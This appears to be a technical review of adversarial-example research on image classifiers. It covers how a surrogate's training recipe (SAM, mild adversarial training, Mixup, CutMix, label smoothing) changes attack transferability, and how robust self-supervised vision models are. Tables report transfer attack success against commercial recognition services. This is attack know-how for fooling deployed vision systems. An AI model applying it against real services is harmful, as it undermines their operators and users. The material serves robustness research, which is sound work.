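A training recipe affects not only how well a model withstands attack but also how useful it is to an attacker as a surrogate. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, surrogates with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy produced adversarial examples that fooled another network on between 20% and 98% of images, depending on the recipe. Mild adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) made the examples transfer better, while Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing made them transfer worse.

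### Same architecture, different surrogates

These experiments come from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, in which Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s for 50 epochs on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained all the surrogates with SGD, a cosine schedule and a batch size of 128.

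Each augmentation came in five strengths, with three random seeds per setting. For Mixup and CutMix, the strength is the probability of mixing an image, from 0.1 to 0.9. For label smoothing it is the probability taken from the true class, from 0.1 to 0.5. For Cutout it is the maximum width of the blanked region, from 8 to 24 pixels in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image.

The table shows how often PGD examples from the CIFAR-10 surrogates fooled a ResNet-50 with standard training, at a budget of 8/255. The accuracies come from a single seed.

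| Surrogate's recipe | Success on the ResNet-50 target | Surrogate's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | 94.40% |
| Mixup, weakest | 57.1% | 95.04% |
| Mixup, strongest | 31.3% | 96.13% |
| CutMix, weakest | 46.4% | 95.45% |
| CutMix, strongest | 19.5% | 95.93% |
| Cutout, weakest | 78.7% | 95.09% |
| Cutout, strongest | 63.9% | 95.79% |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 47.5% | 94.84% |
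| Label smoothing, strongest | 50.7% | 94.35% |
| Mild adversarial training | 87.8% | 94.30% |
| SAM | 97.5% | 95.20% |

The error bars across seeds were below 5 points for every row, so chance does not explain the large gaps. The pattern was similar on ImageNette. Against a DenseNet-121 target (another CNN) with the same budget, the success rate was 42.7% with the standard surrogate, 9.3% with the strongest CutMix surrogate and 72.8% with the SAM surrogate. The gaps are wider in targeted attacks, where the target must return a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks succeeded on 39.4% of images with the standard surrogate and 2.8% with the strongest CutMix surrogate.

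Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a surrogate's adversarial examples transfer. The networks trained with the strongest Mixup and CutMix settings were the most accurate in the table but the two weakest surrogates. Zhang and colleagues use this result as evidence against an earlier claim that models that generalise better also produce more transferable examples. SAM, however, improves both accuracy and transfer.

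### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues explain these differences by gradient similarity and input smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the two models' loss gradients, and a model is smoother when its curvature is lower. Building on work by Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), they prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on both.

Suppose the perturbation δ has length at most ε under the L2 norm. The proof has three main steps:

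1. An example that fools the surrogate F must move the image at least a distance $c_F$ along the direction of F's gradient. In a strongly curved model, the loss can rise in ways that the gradient at the original image does not reveal, so the guaranteed distance is shorter.
2. The gradient directions of the two models, as vectors of length 1, lie at most $\sqrt{2-2\underline{\mathcal{S}}}$ apart, where $\underline{\mathcal{S}}$ is the lowest cosine on any image. The same perturbation therefore moves the image at least $c_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{\mathcal{S}}}$ along the target's gradient.
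3. The target G mislabels the image once this movement reaches $c_G$.

The two distances are

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y') - \ell_F(x,y) - \bar\sigma_F\,\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2}$$

$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y') - \ell_G(x,y) + \bar\sigma_G\,\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

where y′ is any wrong label and $\bar\sigma$ is the model's largest curvature on any image. Combining the final steps of the proof gives

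$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F+\gamma_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_G} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{\mathcal{S}}}$$

In words, transfer is likely when the attack usually fools the surrogate, both models are accurate, the surrogate's loss is nearly linear within the budget, and the two gradients point the same way. An attacker who chooses the surrogate can influence four quantities:

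- The fooling probability, 1 − α, is the chance that the perturbation fools the surrogate itself. A stronger attack raises it.
- The natural risk, $\gamma_F$, is the surrogate's error rate on clean images, which lowers the bound directly.
- Gradient similarity appears under the square root. The penalty is zero when the gradients always point the same way and grows as they diverge.
- Curvature, $\bar\sigma_F$, appears inside $c_F$. A smoother surrogate has a larger $c_F$, which raises the bound.

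The bound is too loose to guarantee anything in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG-16. At that value the square root is about 1.31, so step 2 subtracts more than the full length of the perturbation. Yet 71.4% of PGD examples at 8/255 transferred between these two architectures. The bound is useful for identifying which properties to measure, but the evidence that each one matters has to come from experiments.

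### Why label smoothing is smoother but transfers worse

Networks became steadily smoother on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette as label smoothing increased. Mixup, CutMix and Cutout mostly made networks less smooth on CIFAR-10 and had no consistent effect on ImageNette. If smoothness alone determined transfer, adversarial examples from label-smoothed surrogates should have transferred better than those from standard ones.

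However, their gradients were less aligned with the target's. Label smoothing cut the average cosine similarity with the standard VGG-16's gradients from 0.141 to 0.047. Mixup cut it to 0.035 and CutMix to 0.036, but Cutout, the only one of the four that leaves labels unchanged, cut it only to 0.103. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing labels during training probably alters gradient directions more than changing pixels does. For label smoothing, the loss of similarity hurt transfer more than the gain in smoothness helped it. These opposing effects might also explain why the strongest label smoothing transferred slightly better than the weakest.

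Some of the gain in smoothness may come only from the smaller logits, which can lower the measured curvature without making the gradient's direction any steadier. The smaller scale would not help PGD.

The measured effect of label smoothing on transfer also depends on the attack. With PGD on CIFAR-10, success on the ResNet-50 target was 32 points lower from the surrogate with the weakest label smoothing than from the standard surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack instead, the gap was about 9 points (54.3% against 62.9%), which is comparable to the variation between seeds. PGD may therefore work poorly on label-smoothed networks, as it did in the white-box tests of extreme label smoothing. But on ImageNette, label smoothing still reduced transfer under AutoAttack, with success on DenseNet-121 at 14.2%, compared with 41.0% from the standard surrogate. Mixup and CutMix reduced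 transfer under both attacks on both datasets.

### Why mild adversarial training helps and strong adversarial training hurts

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon reported in 2021 that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget produces better surrogates, meaning models whose adversarial examples transfer better to other models. As the budget used in training grows, transfer first rises and then falls. The "little robustness" in the title of the paper by Zhang and colleagues refers to training with a small budget.

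To explain the rise, they split the adversarial training loss into the ordinary loss and the extra loss that the worst perturbation adds. If the clean image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the extra loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

where σ is the largest curvature at that image. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, with a weight that grows with the square of the budget. The assumption cannot hold exactly, because PGD would have no gradient to follow from a true minimum, but the measurements fit the prediction. Curvature fell steeply at small budgets and then levelled off.

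Gradient similarity fell as the training budget grew, but more gradually than smoothness rose. A small budget therefore increases smoothness substantially while reducing similarity only slightly. Raising the budget further adds almost no smoothness and continues to reduce similarity. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the size of the attack.

Mild adversarial training improves transfer to some targets but not others. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised attack success on ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 87.8% but lowered it on DenseNet-121 from 93.0% to 92.2%. The gains were larger on ImageNette, where success on MobileNetV2, a small CNN, rose from 18.3% to 59.3%.

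### How SAM improves a surrogate

SAM changes how the optimiser updates the weights and leaves the images and labels alone. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w \;\max_{\|w'-w\|_2\le\rho} L(w')$$

where ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst neighbour exactly would take too long, so SAM estimates it. The optimiser takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

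$$\nabla L_{\text{SAM}}(w) \approx \nabla L\left(w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}\right)$$

SAM smooths the loss as a function of the weights, but the smoothing carries over only partly to the loss as a function of the pixels. Two methods that act on the pixels directly made the networks smoother. Input gradient regularisation penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image, and Jacobian regularisation does the same for the gradients of the logits.

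On CIFAR-10, SAM nevertheless produced better surrogates than either method in most comparisons, probably because it increased gradient similarity. SAM raised the gradient cosine similarity with the standard VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196, while input gradient regularisation left it almost unchanged at 0.139. On ImageNette the ranking reversed, with success rates on DenseNet-121 of 72.8% for SAM, 85.6% for input gradient regularisation and 87.0% for Jacobian regularisation. Zhang and colleagues also combined SAM with Jacobian regularisation, which gave success rates of 98.6% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 target and 93.6% on the ImageNette DenseNet-121.

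It is unclear why SAM brings a model's gradients closer to those of other models. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation they call speculative, based on a theoretical link between SAM and Bayesian learning, which averages over many plausible networks. Attacking one SAM network may therefore be somewhat like attacking an ensemble, which is known to improve transfer.

The benefit can also fade with further training. When Zhang and colleagues continued training SAM surrogates with plain SGD at a high constant learning rate and attacked the resulting networks together, the attack success rate on the ResNet-50 target fell from 97.5% to 93.1%. Early stopping and learning-rate decay can also affect transfer, so a fair comparison of surrogates must also use the same training schedule.

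### How well the two properties predict transfer

Across Zhang and colleagues' surrogates, gradient similarity correlated with transfer success at 0.59 to 0.92, and smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77, depending on the target and attack budget. Together, the two explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success. Adding clean accuracy and the probability of fooling the surrogate raised this only slightly, to between 71% and 94%.

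As the perturbation budget grows, transfer success correlates less with gradient similarity and more with smoothness. For the ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation with similarity fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This makes sense because similarity describes the gradients at the original image, and the further the attack moves from that image, the more it matters that the gradients stay the same. Zhang and colleagues connect this to an older finding by Demontis and colleagues that less complex surrogates transfer better. A smoother loss should have fewer and wider local optima, so an attack is less likely to get stuck in one that is specific to the surrogate.

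The correlation between clean accuracy and transfer was weak, ranging from −0.26 to 0.29. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept their surrogates accurate, so the result is weak evidence about surrogates that classify badly. The correlations also have limited use for an attacker, who can measure a surrogate's smoothness but not its similarity to an unknown target.

### Does a shift in the training data explain it?

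Zhang and colleagues propose that augmentation and adversarial training both reduce the similarity between models because they change the distribution of training examples, including their labels. Two models trained on the same distribution should, on average, have better-aligned gradients than two trained on different ones. Adversarial training adds images outside the distribution of natural photographs, and adds more of them as the perturbation budget grows.

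If this is right, a surrogate trained with Mixup should align well with a target trained with Mixup, and it does. The cosine between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a Mixup-trained VGG-16 rose from 0.038 with standard training of the surrogate to 0.160 with Mixup. For CutMix and label smoothing, matching the recipes raised the cosine by only 0.008 each.

The transfer rates did not follow this pattern. The table shows how often adversarial examples fooled VGG-16 targets trained with each recipe when the examples were made on a standard surrogate, a surrogate trained with the target's own recipe, or a surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation.

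| Target's recipe | Standard surrogate | Surrogate with the target's recipe | SAM and Jacobian regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 69.25% | 54.43% | 94.49% |
| CutMix | 79.49% | 54.57% | 97.57% |
| Cutout | 76.33% | 79.11% | 97.02% |
| Label smoothing | 72.34% | 46.66% | 96.92% |

The Mixup surrogate had about four times the standard surrogate's gradient similarity to the Mixup target, yet it fooled that target less often. This may be because Mixup makes models less smooth, so gradients that agree at the original image may diverge after a few attack steps. The label-smoothed target fits the theory even less well. Its gradient cosine with the standard surrogate was only 0.014, compared with 0.135 for the Cutout target, but the success rates against the two targets differed by just 4 points. Gradient similarity therefore seems much better for ranking surrogates against one fixed target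 than for ranking targets.

The original Mixup paper did not test transfer from a surrogate trained with Mixup. In these later experiments, such a surrogate exposed no greater weakness in the Mixup target, but a stronger surrogate did. Success rates above 94% on all four targets mean that none of these augmentations gave much protection. The SAT score averages both directions of transfer, so it would not separate a recipe's effect on a model as a surrogate from its effect on the model as a target.

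Matching the surrogate's training recipe to the target's did help when the target was adversarially trained. Against a VGG-16 adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack success rate rose from 22.49% with a standard surrogate to 69.56% with a surrogate trained the same way as the target.

### Mixed images with a teacher's labels

*Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (Yang, Xiao and Yu, 2022) provides a second test. "Dark knowledge" is the information in a model's probabilities for the wrong classes, which an ordinary label omits. For example, a photograph labelled "papillon" usually shares features with other dog breeds, so a trained network gives those breeds some probability.

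Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet and used them to attack nine target models, six of which had some defence against adversarial examples. The attack combined momentum with random image transformations, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. With ordinary labels, the average success rate across the nine targets was 60.4% without mixing, 58.4% with Cutout, 53.5% with Mixup and 52.0% with CutMix. This agrees with the ranking Zhang and colleagues found.

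They then kept the CutMix images but replaced the mixed labels with a teacher network's probabilities for each image. The teacher was another ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Average success rose to 78.3%. The two recipes differed only in their labels, and the one with the teacher's labels improved transfer, so the unusual images cannot be what harms transfer in standard CutMix.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that mixing helps because it makes the teacher's probabilities more informative. On ordinary training images, the teacher was so confident that its probabilities nearly matched the hard labels. FGSM examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled a DenseNet-121 73.0% of the time. Examples from a surrogate trained on the teacher's probabilities fooled it 74.1% of the time without mixing and 90.7% with CutMix.

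The distribution-shift explanation is too broad to fit these results. CutMix with a teacher's labels also changes both images and labels, so if any large shift harmed transfer, it should produce a weaker surrogate. Transfer seems to depend on how the new examples change the function that the network learns. A mixed label, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, trains the network to respond in proportion to the area each source image covers, which an ordinary network does not do. The teacher's label instead trains the surrogate to behave like an ordinary network on unfamiliar images. That should keep its gradients close to those of ordinary target networks, though Yang and colleagues did not measure gradient similarity or smoothness.

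This account would also apply to label smoothing, whose soft labels give every wrong class the same probability and so carry no information about what else the image resembles. Imitating one particular teacher's gradients is probably not the whole explanation, because adversarial examples from DenseNet-121 surrogates transferred better with a ResNet-18 teacher than with a DenseNet-121 teacher. On Inception-v3, for example, they reached 97.8% with the ResNet-18 teacher and 92.6% with the DenseNet-121 teacher.

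The method also adds to the benefit of mild adversarial training. Yang and colleagues used a slightly robust ResNet-18 as a teacher and trained a new ResNet-18 on its outputs for CutMix images. The success rate of targeted attacks on Inception-v3 rose from 46.2% when the attacks were crafted on the teacher to 63.1% when they were crafted on the student.

### Do default recipes hold back vision transformers?

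Several studies have found that adversarial examples made on ViTs transfer less well than those made on CNNs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual training recipe may be partly responsible, because ViTs tend to rely on heavy augmentation.

One study compared public ViT-B/16 models for ImageNet. The default model was pretrained on a large dataset, then fine-tuned with Mixup and RandAugment, while the SAM model was trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. PGD examples at 16/255 fooled a DenseNet-121 on 37.6% of images when crafted on the default model and on 69.9% when crafted on the SAM model. The SAM model's examples also fooled the other five CNN targets more often, even though its clean accuracy was lower (80.2% compared with 84.5%).

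The comparison shows that the weak transfer of the default ViT-B/16 is not a fixed property of its architecture. Augmentation could be the cause, but the two models also differed in their optimiser and pretraining data. Training one ViT from scratch with SAM and Mixup, and another with neither, would help separate these effects.

### Conflicting evidence from commercial systems

Zhang and colleagues dispute an earlier large study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which they quote as finding no strong correlation between transfer and either data augmentation or adversarial training. The study attacked image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. It tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack on two tasks, object recognition and gender classification, with 200 starting images per task. It also found that no surrogate architecture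 was best overall.

Zhang and colleagues tried their own ImageNette surrogates on three of these services, using code from the earlier study. The table gives success rates at 16/255.

| Surrogate's recipe | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Mixup | 10.8% | 39.6% | 33.8% |
| CutMix | 10.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Label smoothing | 12.0% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
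| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 24.0% | 60.4% | 82.6% |
| Adversarial training, budget 5 | 16.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% |

The augmentations clearly weakened the surrogates on Baidu and Alibaba, but the differences on Amazon were small. The smaller adversarial training budget did better than the larger one on all three services. At this attack budget, though, the larger training budget still did better than standard training on Amazon and Alibaba.

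The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different augmentations. Mao and colleagues tested colour changes, flips, rotations, and affine and perspective distortions, but not Mixup, CutMix or label smoothing. All the augmentations they tested keep the original label, as does Cutout, which had the smallest effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Mao and colleagues' training method may also have hidden an effect on transfer. For the object task, they trained only the last layer of their pretrained surrogates, so augmentation could barely change the features that shape the gradients. The surrogates without pretraining were trained on only about 4,000 images. They also compared only one adversarially trained version of each surrogate with the ordinary one. If transfer rises and then falls as the training budget increases, a single setting could transfer better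 than, worse than or as well as standard training.

### Image transformations during the attack

Work on transfer also uses "augmentation" for a different technique, which leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. At each step of the attack, the attacker makes several altered copies of the current image, computes the loss gradient on each, and follows the average:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(D_i(x_t)),\,y\big)$$

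Here $D_i$ is a transformation such as a resize, a shift or a colour change. The averaging discourages perturbations that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels on one network.

*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) explored 46 augmentation techniques for improving transfer. Simple colour changes, such as converting images to greyscale, worked well alongside standard transformations, and adding more transformations rarely reduced transfer. The best combination reached an average transfer rate of 91.8% against adversarially trained ImageNet models, compared with at most 82.5% for earlier attacks.

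Training a surrogate with Mixup makes its adversarial examples transfer less well, but mixing images during the attack can improve transfer. The Admix attack does this by adding a faint copy of another image to the input at each step. It keeps the original label and does not change what the surrogate has learned. Yun and colleagues argue that transformations during the attack smooth the surrogate's gradients. If so, the attacker gets smoother gradients while avoiding the loss of similarity to the target model that training on mixed labels causes.

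The surrogate's recipe still matters when the attacker uses these transformations. In the ViT-B/16 experiment, adding momentum and random resizing to the attack raised its success rate on DenseNet-121 from 37.6% to 75.3% when the default model was the surrogate. With the SAM model as the surrogate, the same attack reached 95.6%.

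## Are self-supervised models easier or harder to fool than supervised ones?

Self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, has no consistent effect on adversarial vulnerability. Masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn to fill in missing pixels, were easier to fool than a supervised network with the same backbone. Other self-supervised models can be easier or harder to fool than supervised ones, depending on the method, the backbone and how users add the classifier after pretraining.

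Everything above concerns standard pretraining. Another approach adds adversarial perturbations during pretraining. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) reviews this approach, and *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to masked modelling.

### Masked modelling

Masked methods differ mainly in what the network predicts. MAE predicts the raw pixel values of each hidden patch. BEiT and PeCo use a separate network, the tokenizer, to assign each patch an entry from a fixed codebook, then train the main network to predict each hidden patch's entry. An entry describes roughly what a patch contains and leaves out most of its fine detail.

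*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared these three methods with supervised training and with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. Every model was a ViT-B/16. The masked methods had 800 epochs of pretraining, and the self-supervised models had 100 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet before testing. The attacks were 20-step PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner (C&W), which works on the gap between logits. The table gives accuracy.

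| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | C&W, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 21.6% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 5.9% |

MAE has the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under every attack. The ranking of the other models varies more with the attack. PeCo is much more accurate than the supervised network under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack. At 1/255, every model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.4% or less, so that test cannot show which is more robust.

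These budgets are tiny. A change of 0.5/255 is half of one brightness level, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The results therefore show how sensitive the models are, but not how well they would withstand a larger budget such as 8/255.

MAE also does worst under the L2 norm, although the size of the gap depends on the attack. Under PGD with a budget of about 0.39, MAE kept 58.4% accuracy and the supervised network 58.7%. AutoAttack with a budget of 0.2 reduced MAE to 5.9%, compared with 13.7% for the supervised network and 15.9% to 20.9% for the others. AutoAttack is the better guide because it did far more damage with about half the budget. The L2 version of PGD was probably badly tuned.

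### The frequency explanation

An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while its high frequencies carry fine texture and noise. Huang and colleagues argue that predicting raw pixels forces MAE to encode fine detail of little use for recognising objects. Adversarial perturbations on natural images mostly occupy the medium and high frequencies, so a network that relies more on those frequencies should be easier to fool.

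To test this, they removed the medium and high frequencies from clean ImageNet images and measured accuracy at different cut-offs. MAE lost more accuracy than the supervised network and the other pretrained models. They also computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each frequency component, and MAE's gradients were larger at medium and high frequencies.

Both results suggest that MAE depends more on fine detail, but neither shows that this dependence causes the vulnerability. Huang and colleagues came closer by changing what the network learns to predict. They added a second loss to MAE's pretraining, which rewards reconstructions that produce the right features in a small pretrained ViT. Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, slightly above the supervised network's 8.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 0.0% to 2.3%.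 The prediction target therefore seems to matter, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the second loss also passes on any information about objects in the small ViT's features.

The proposed defence is less convincing as evidence. It adds learned patterns to the medium and high frequencies of each test image to limit what an attacker can do there. PGD accuracy at 1/255 rose to 69.3%, compared with 2.6% when the patterns filled the low frequencies, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 15.9%. Part of the difference between the two attacks came from a non-differentiable step that picks a pattern for each image. With a differentiable version of that step, accuracy was 53.8% under PGD, still far above the 14.0% under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent gain therefore arises because PGD is a weak attack against this defence.

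Fine-tuning could also explain part of MAE's weakness. Recipes for pretrained ViTs often use layer-wise learning-rate decay, which gives layer l of L the rate

$$\eta_l = \eta\, d^{\,L-l}$$

With d below 1, early layers change less than late ones. Huang and colleagues note that MAE often uses a different value of d from BEiT and PeCo, which lets fine-tuning change its pretrained layers more. They found that perturbations disturbed MAE's features about as much as BEiT's and PeCo's until the last three layers, where MAE's moved much further. They suspect that fine-tuning changes those layers most in MAE because features for predicting pixels suit classification poorly. Fine-tuning all the models with the same d would show how much of the gap comes from pretraining.

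### Contrastive and other discriminative methods

Discriminative methods compare the network's features for different views of the training images, without reconstructing anything. SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive, meaning that they push the features of different images apart. BYOL and DINO instead train one copy of the network to match the output of another. SwAV groups images into clusters. Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage individual features from duplicating one another.

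*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares public ResNet-50s from all seven methods, each with a linear classifier on frozen features, to PyTorch's supervised ResNet-50. The ImageNet tests used 18 attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image and 16 universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every image.

| Model | Clean | PGD, L∞, 0.25/255 | PGD, L2, 0.5 | Average, per-image attacks | Average, universal attacks |
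|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1% | 35.3% | 1.9% | 31.4% | 38.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.4% | 4.8% | 34.0% | 47.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.4% | 5.2% | 33.1% | 40.2% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 42.4% | 5.2% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.6% | 3.4% | 32.9% | 45.8% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 26.5% | 0.7% | 27.9% | 37.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 25.7% | 0.7% | 27.3% | 41.9% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 0.9% | 26.6% | 38.3% |

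Under per-image attacks on ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised models that Çağatan and colleagues tested were more robust than the supervised one, while SwAV, DINO and SimCLR were less robust. They nonetheless conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust on ImageNet.

The paper also ranks models in a way that helps SimCLR, by the percentage of clean accuracy lost, averaged over all 34 attacks. SimCLR lost 53% and the supervised model 55%, yet the supervised model was still more accurate under attack (34.5% compared with 32.1%). The relative measure avoids counting images that a model already gets wrong. But SimCLR classifies fewer images correctly without an attack, and those are probably the easier ones.

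The averages also include attacks that reveal little about the models. One attack reduced every model's accuracy to zero, and another, which changes a single pixel, left them all between 66% and 73%. PGD at 0.25/255 was probably too weak as well, because doubling its steps from 20 to 40 slightly raised every model's accuracy. A step size too large for such a small budget would produce this pattern. The L2 attack was much more damaging and split the models into the same two groups.

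### The opposite conclusion

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) found in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that contrastive models were easier to fool than supervised ones. Their CIFAR experiments control the training recipe much better than a comparison of public checkpoints can, because they trained every ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentation. They averaged results over five runs. One of the supervised models also used a contrastive loss, but it used labels to decide which images should have similar features. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 1/255.

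| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The two contrastive models are the closest comparison because they differ mainly in whether the loss uses labels. The model trained without labels did worse on both datasets, although part of the gap on CIFAR-100 comes from that model's lower clean accuracy.

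Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives. For an image x, an augmented copy x⁺ and other images $x_i^-$, the self-supervised loss is

$$-\log\frac{s(x,x^+)}{s(x,x^+)+\sum_i s(x,x_i^-)}, \qquad s(x,y)=\exp\big(f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau\big)$$

where f gives the features, scaled to length 1, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. Without labels, the loss treats two different photographs of cats as a negative pair and pushes their features apart. Each class then spreads out, and its members end up closer to other classes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for the supervised contrastive model, and 1.19 times for the self-supervised one. Detecting and removing likely false negatives closed up to 68% of the robustness gap, which is good evidence that they contribute to it.

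The explanation works less well for the public ImageNet models. About one in ten random image pairs shares a class on CIFAR-10, but only about one in a thousand on ImageNet, so false negatives should matter less there. MoCo v3, which pushes different images apart, did best on average among the ResNet-50s, while DINO, which doesn't, did worse than the supervised model under per-image attacks. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 and found no useful correlation with robustness.

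The two papers' measurements disagree less than their conclusions. Gupta and colleagues also attacked public ResNet-50s, using AutoAttack at 0.25/255. BYOL kept 17.3% accuracy, the supervised model 16.2%, SwAV 10.8% and SimCLR 4.4%. Çağatan and colleagues likewise found BYOL more robust than the supervised model, and SwAV and SimCLR less robust. But they tested Barlow Twins, VICReg and a ResNet-50 version of MoCo v3 as well, all of which did well, so the choice of methods explains much of the difference in the papers' conclusions.

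The ranking of methods also changes with the backbone. Under the L2 attack in the table, replacing the ResNet-50 with a ViT of similar size raised DINO's accuracy from 0.7% to 13.6% and lowered MoCo v3's from 4.8% to 2.1%.

### From linear probing to fine-tuning

On top of the frozen features f(x), linear probing learns a set of weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class k. The gap between the logits of the true class y and another class k is

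$$G(x) = (w_y-w_k)^\top f(x) + b_y - b_k$$

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x G = J_f(x)^\top (w_y-w_k)$$

where $J_f$ holds the derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. As with label smoothing, the smallest perturbation that fools the model is roughly G divided by the summed size of this gradient's entries. Probing can change which features the classifier relies on, but it can't make any feature less sensitive to the pixels. Fine-tuning can, because it also changes f and therefore $J_f$. By the end, both kinds of model have been trained on the same labels, and pretraining survives only through its effect on the starting weights.

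Çağatan and colleagues also tested both approaches on other image-recognition datasets, including CIFAR-10, pet breeds and aircraft. After linear probing, all seven self-supervised models had higher average accuracy under attack across these datasets than the supervised model. Under per-image attacks, their average accuracy was 28.2% to 35.2%, compared with 27.5% for the supervised model. On ImageNet, SwAV, DINO and SimCLR had done worse than the supervised model. A plausible reason is that the supervised model's features were trained to separate ImageNet's classes, which gave it an advantage there but not on new classes.

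Fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably and made the models less vulnerable overall, cutting the average loss of accuracy under per-image attacks from 60% to 49%. Under these attacks, the rank correlation between a model's vulnerability on ImageNet and its vulnerability on the new datasets was 0.79 after probing but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. Under universal perturbations, it was 0.83 after probing and 0.88 after fine-tuning. With only eight models, these correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that fine-tuning largely changes how the models rank under per-image attacks. MoCo v3 still lost the least accuracy of any model.

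Fine-tuning a model instead of probing it can change its result substantially. Under FGSM at 0.25/255 on CIFAR-10, SwAV went from the worst model to the best, as its accuracy rose from 19.4% with probing to 79.9% with fine-tuning, while the supervised model's rose from 42.8% to 62.3%. However, FGSM is an unreliable measure of robustness here. The probed SwAV model's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 47.5% when the budget increased from 0.25/255 to 1/255. True robustness can't improve with a larger budget, because the attacker can still use the smaller perturbation.

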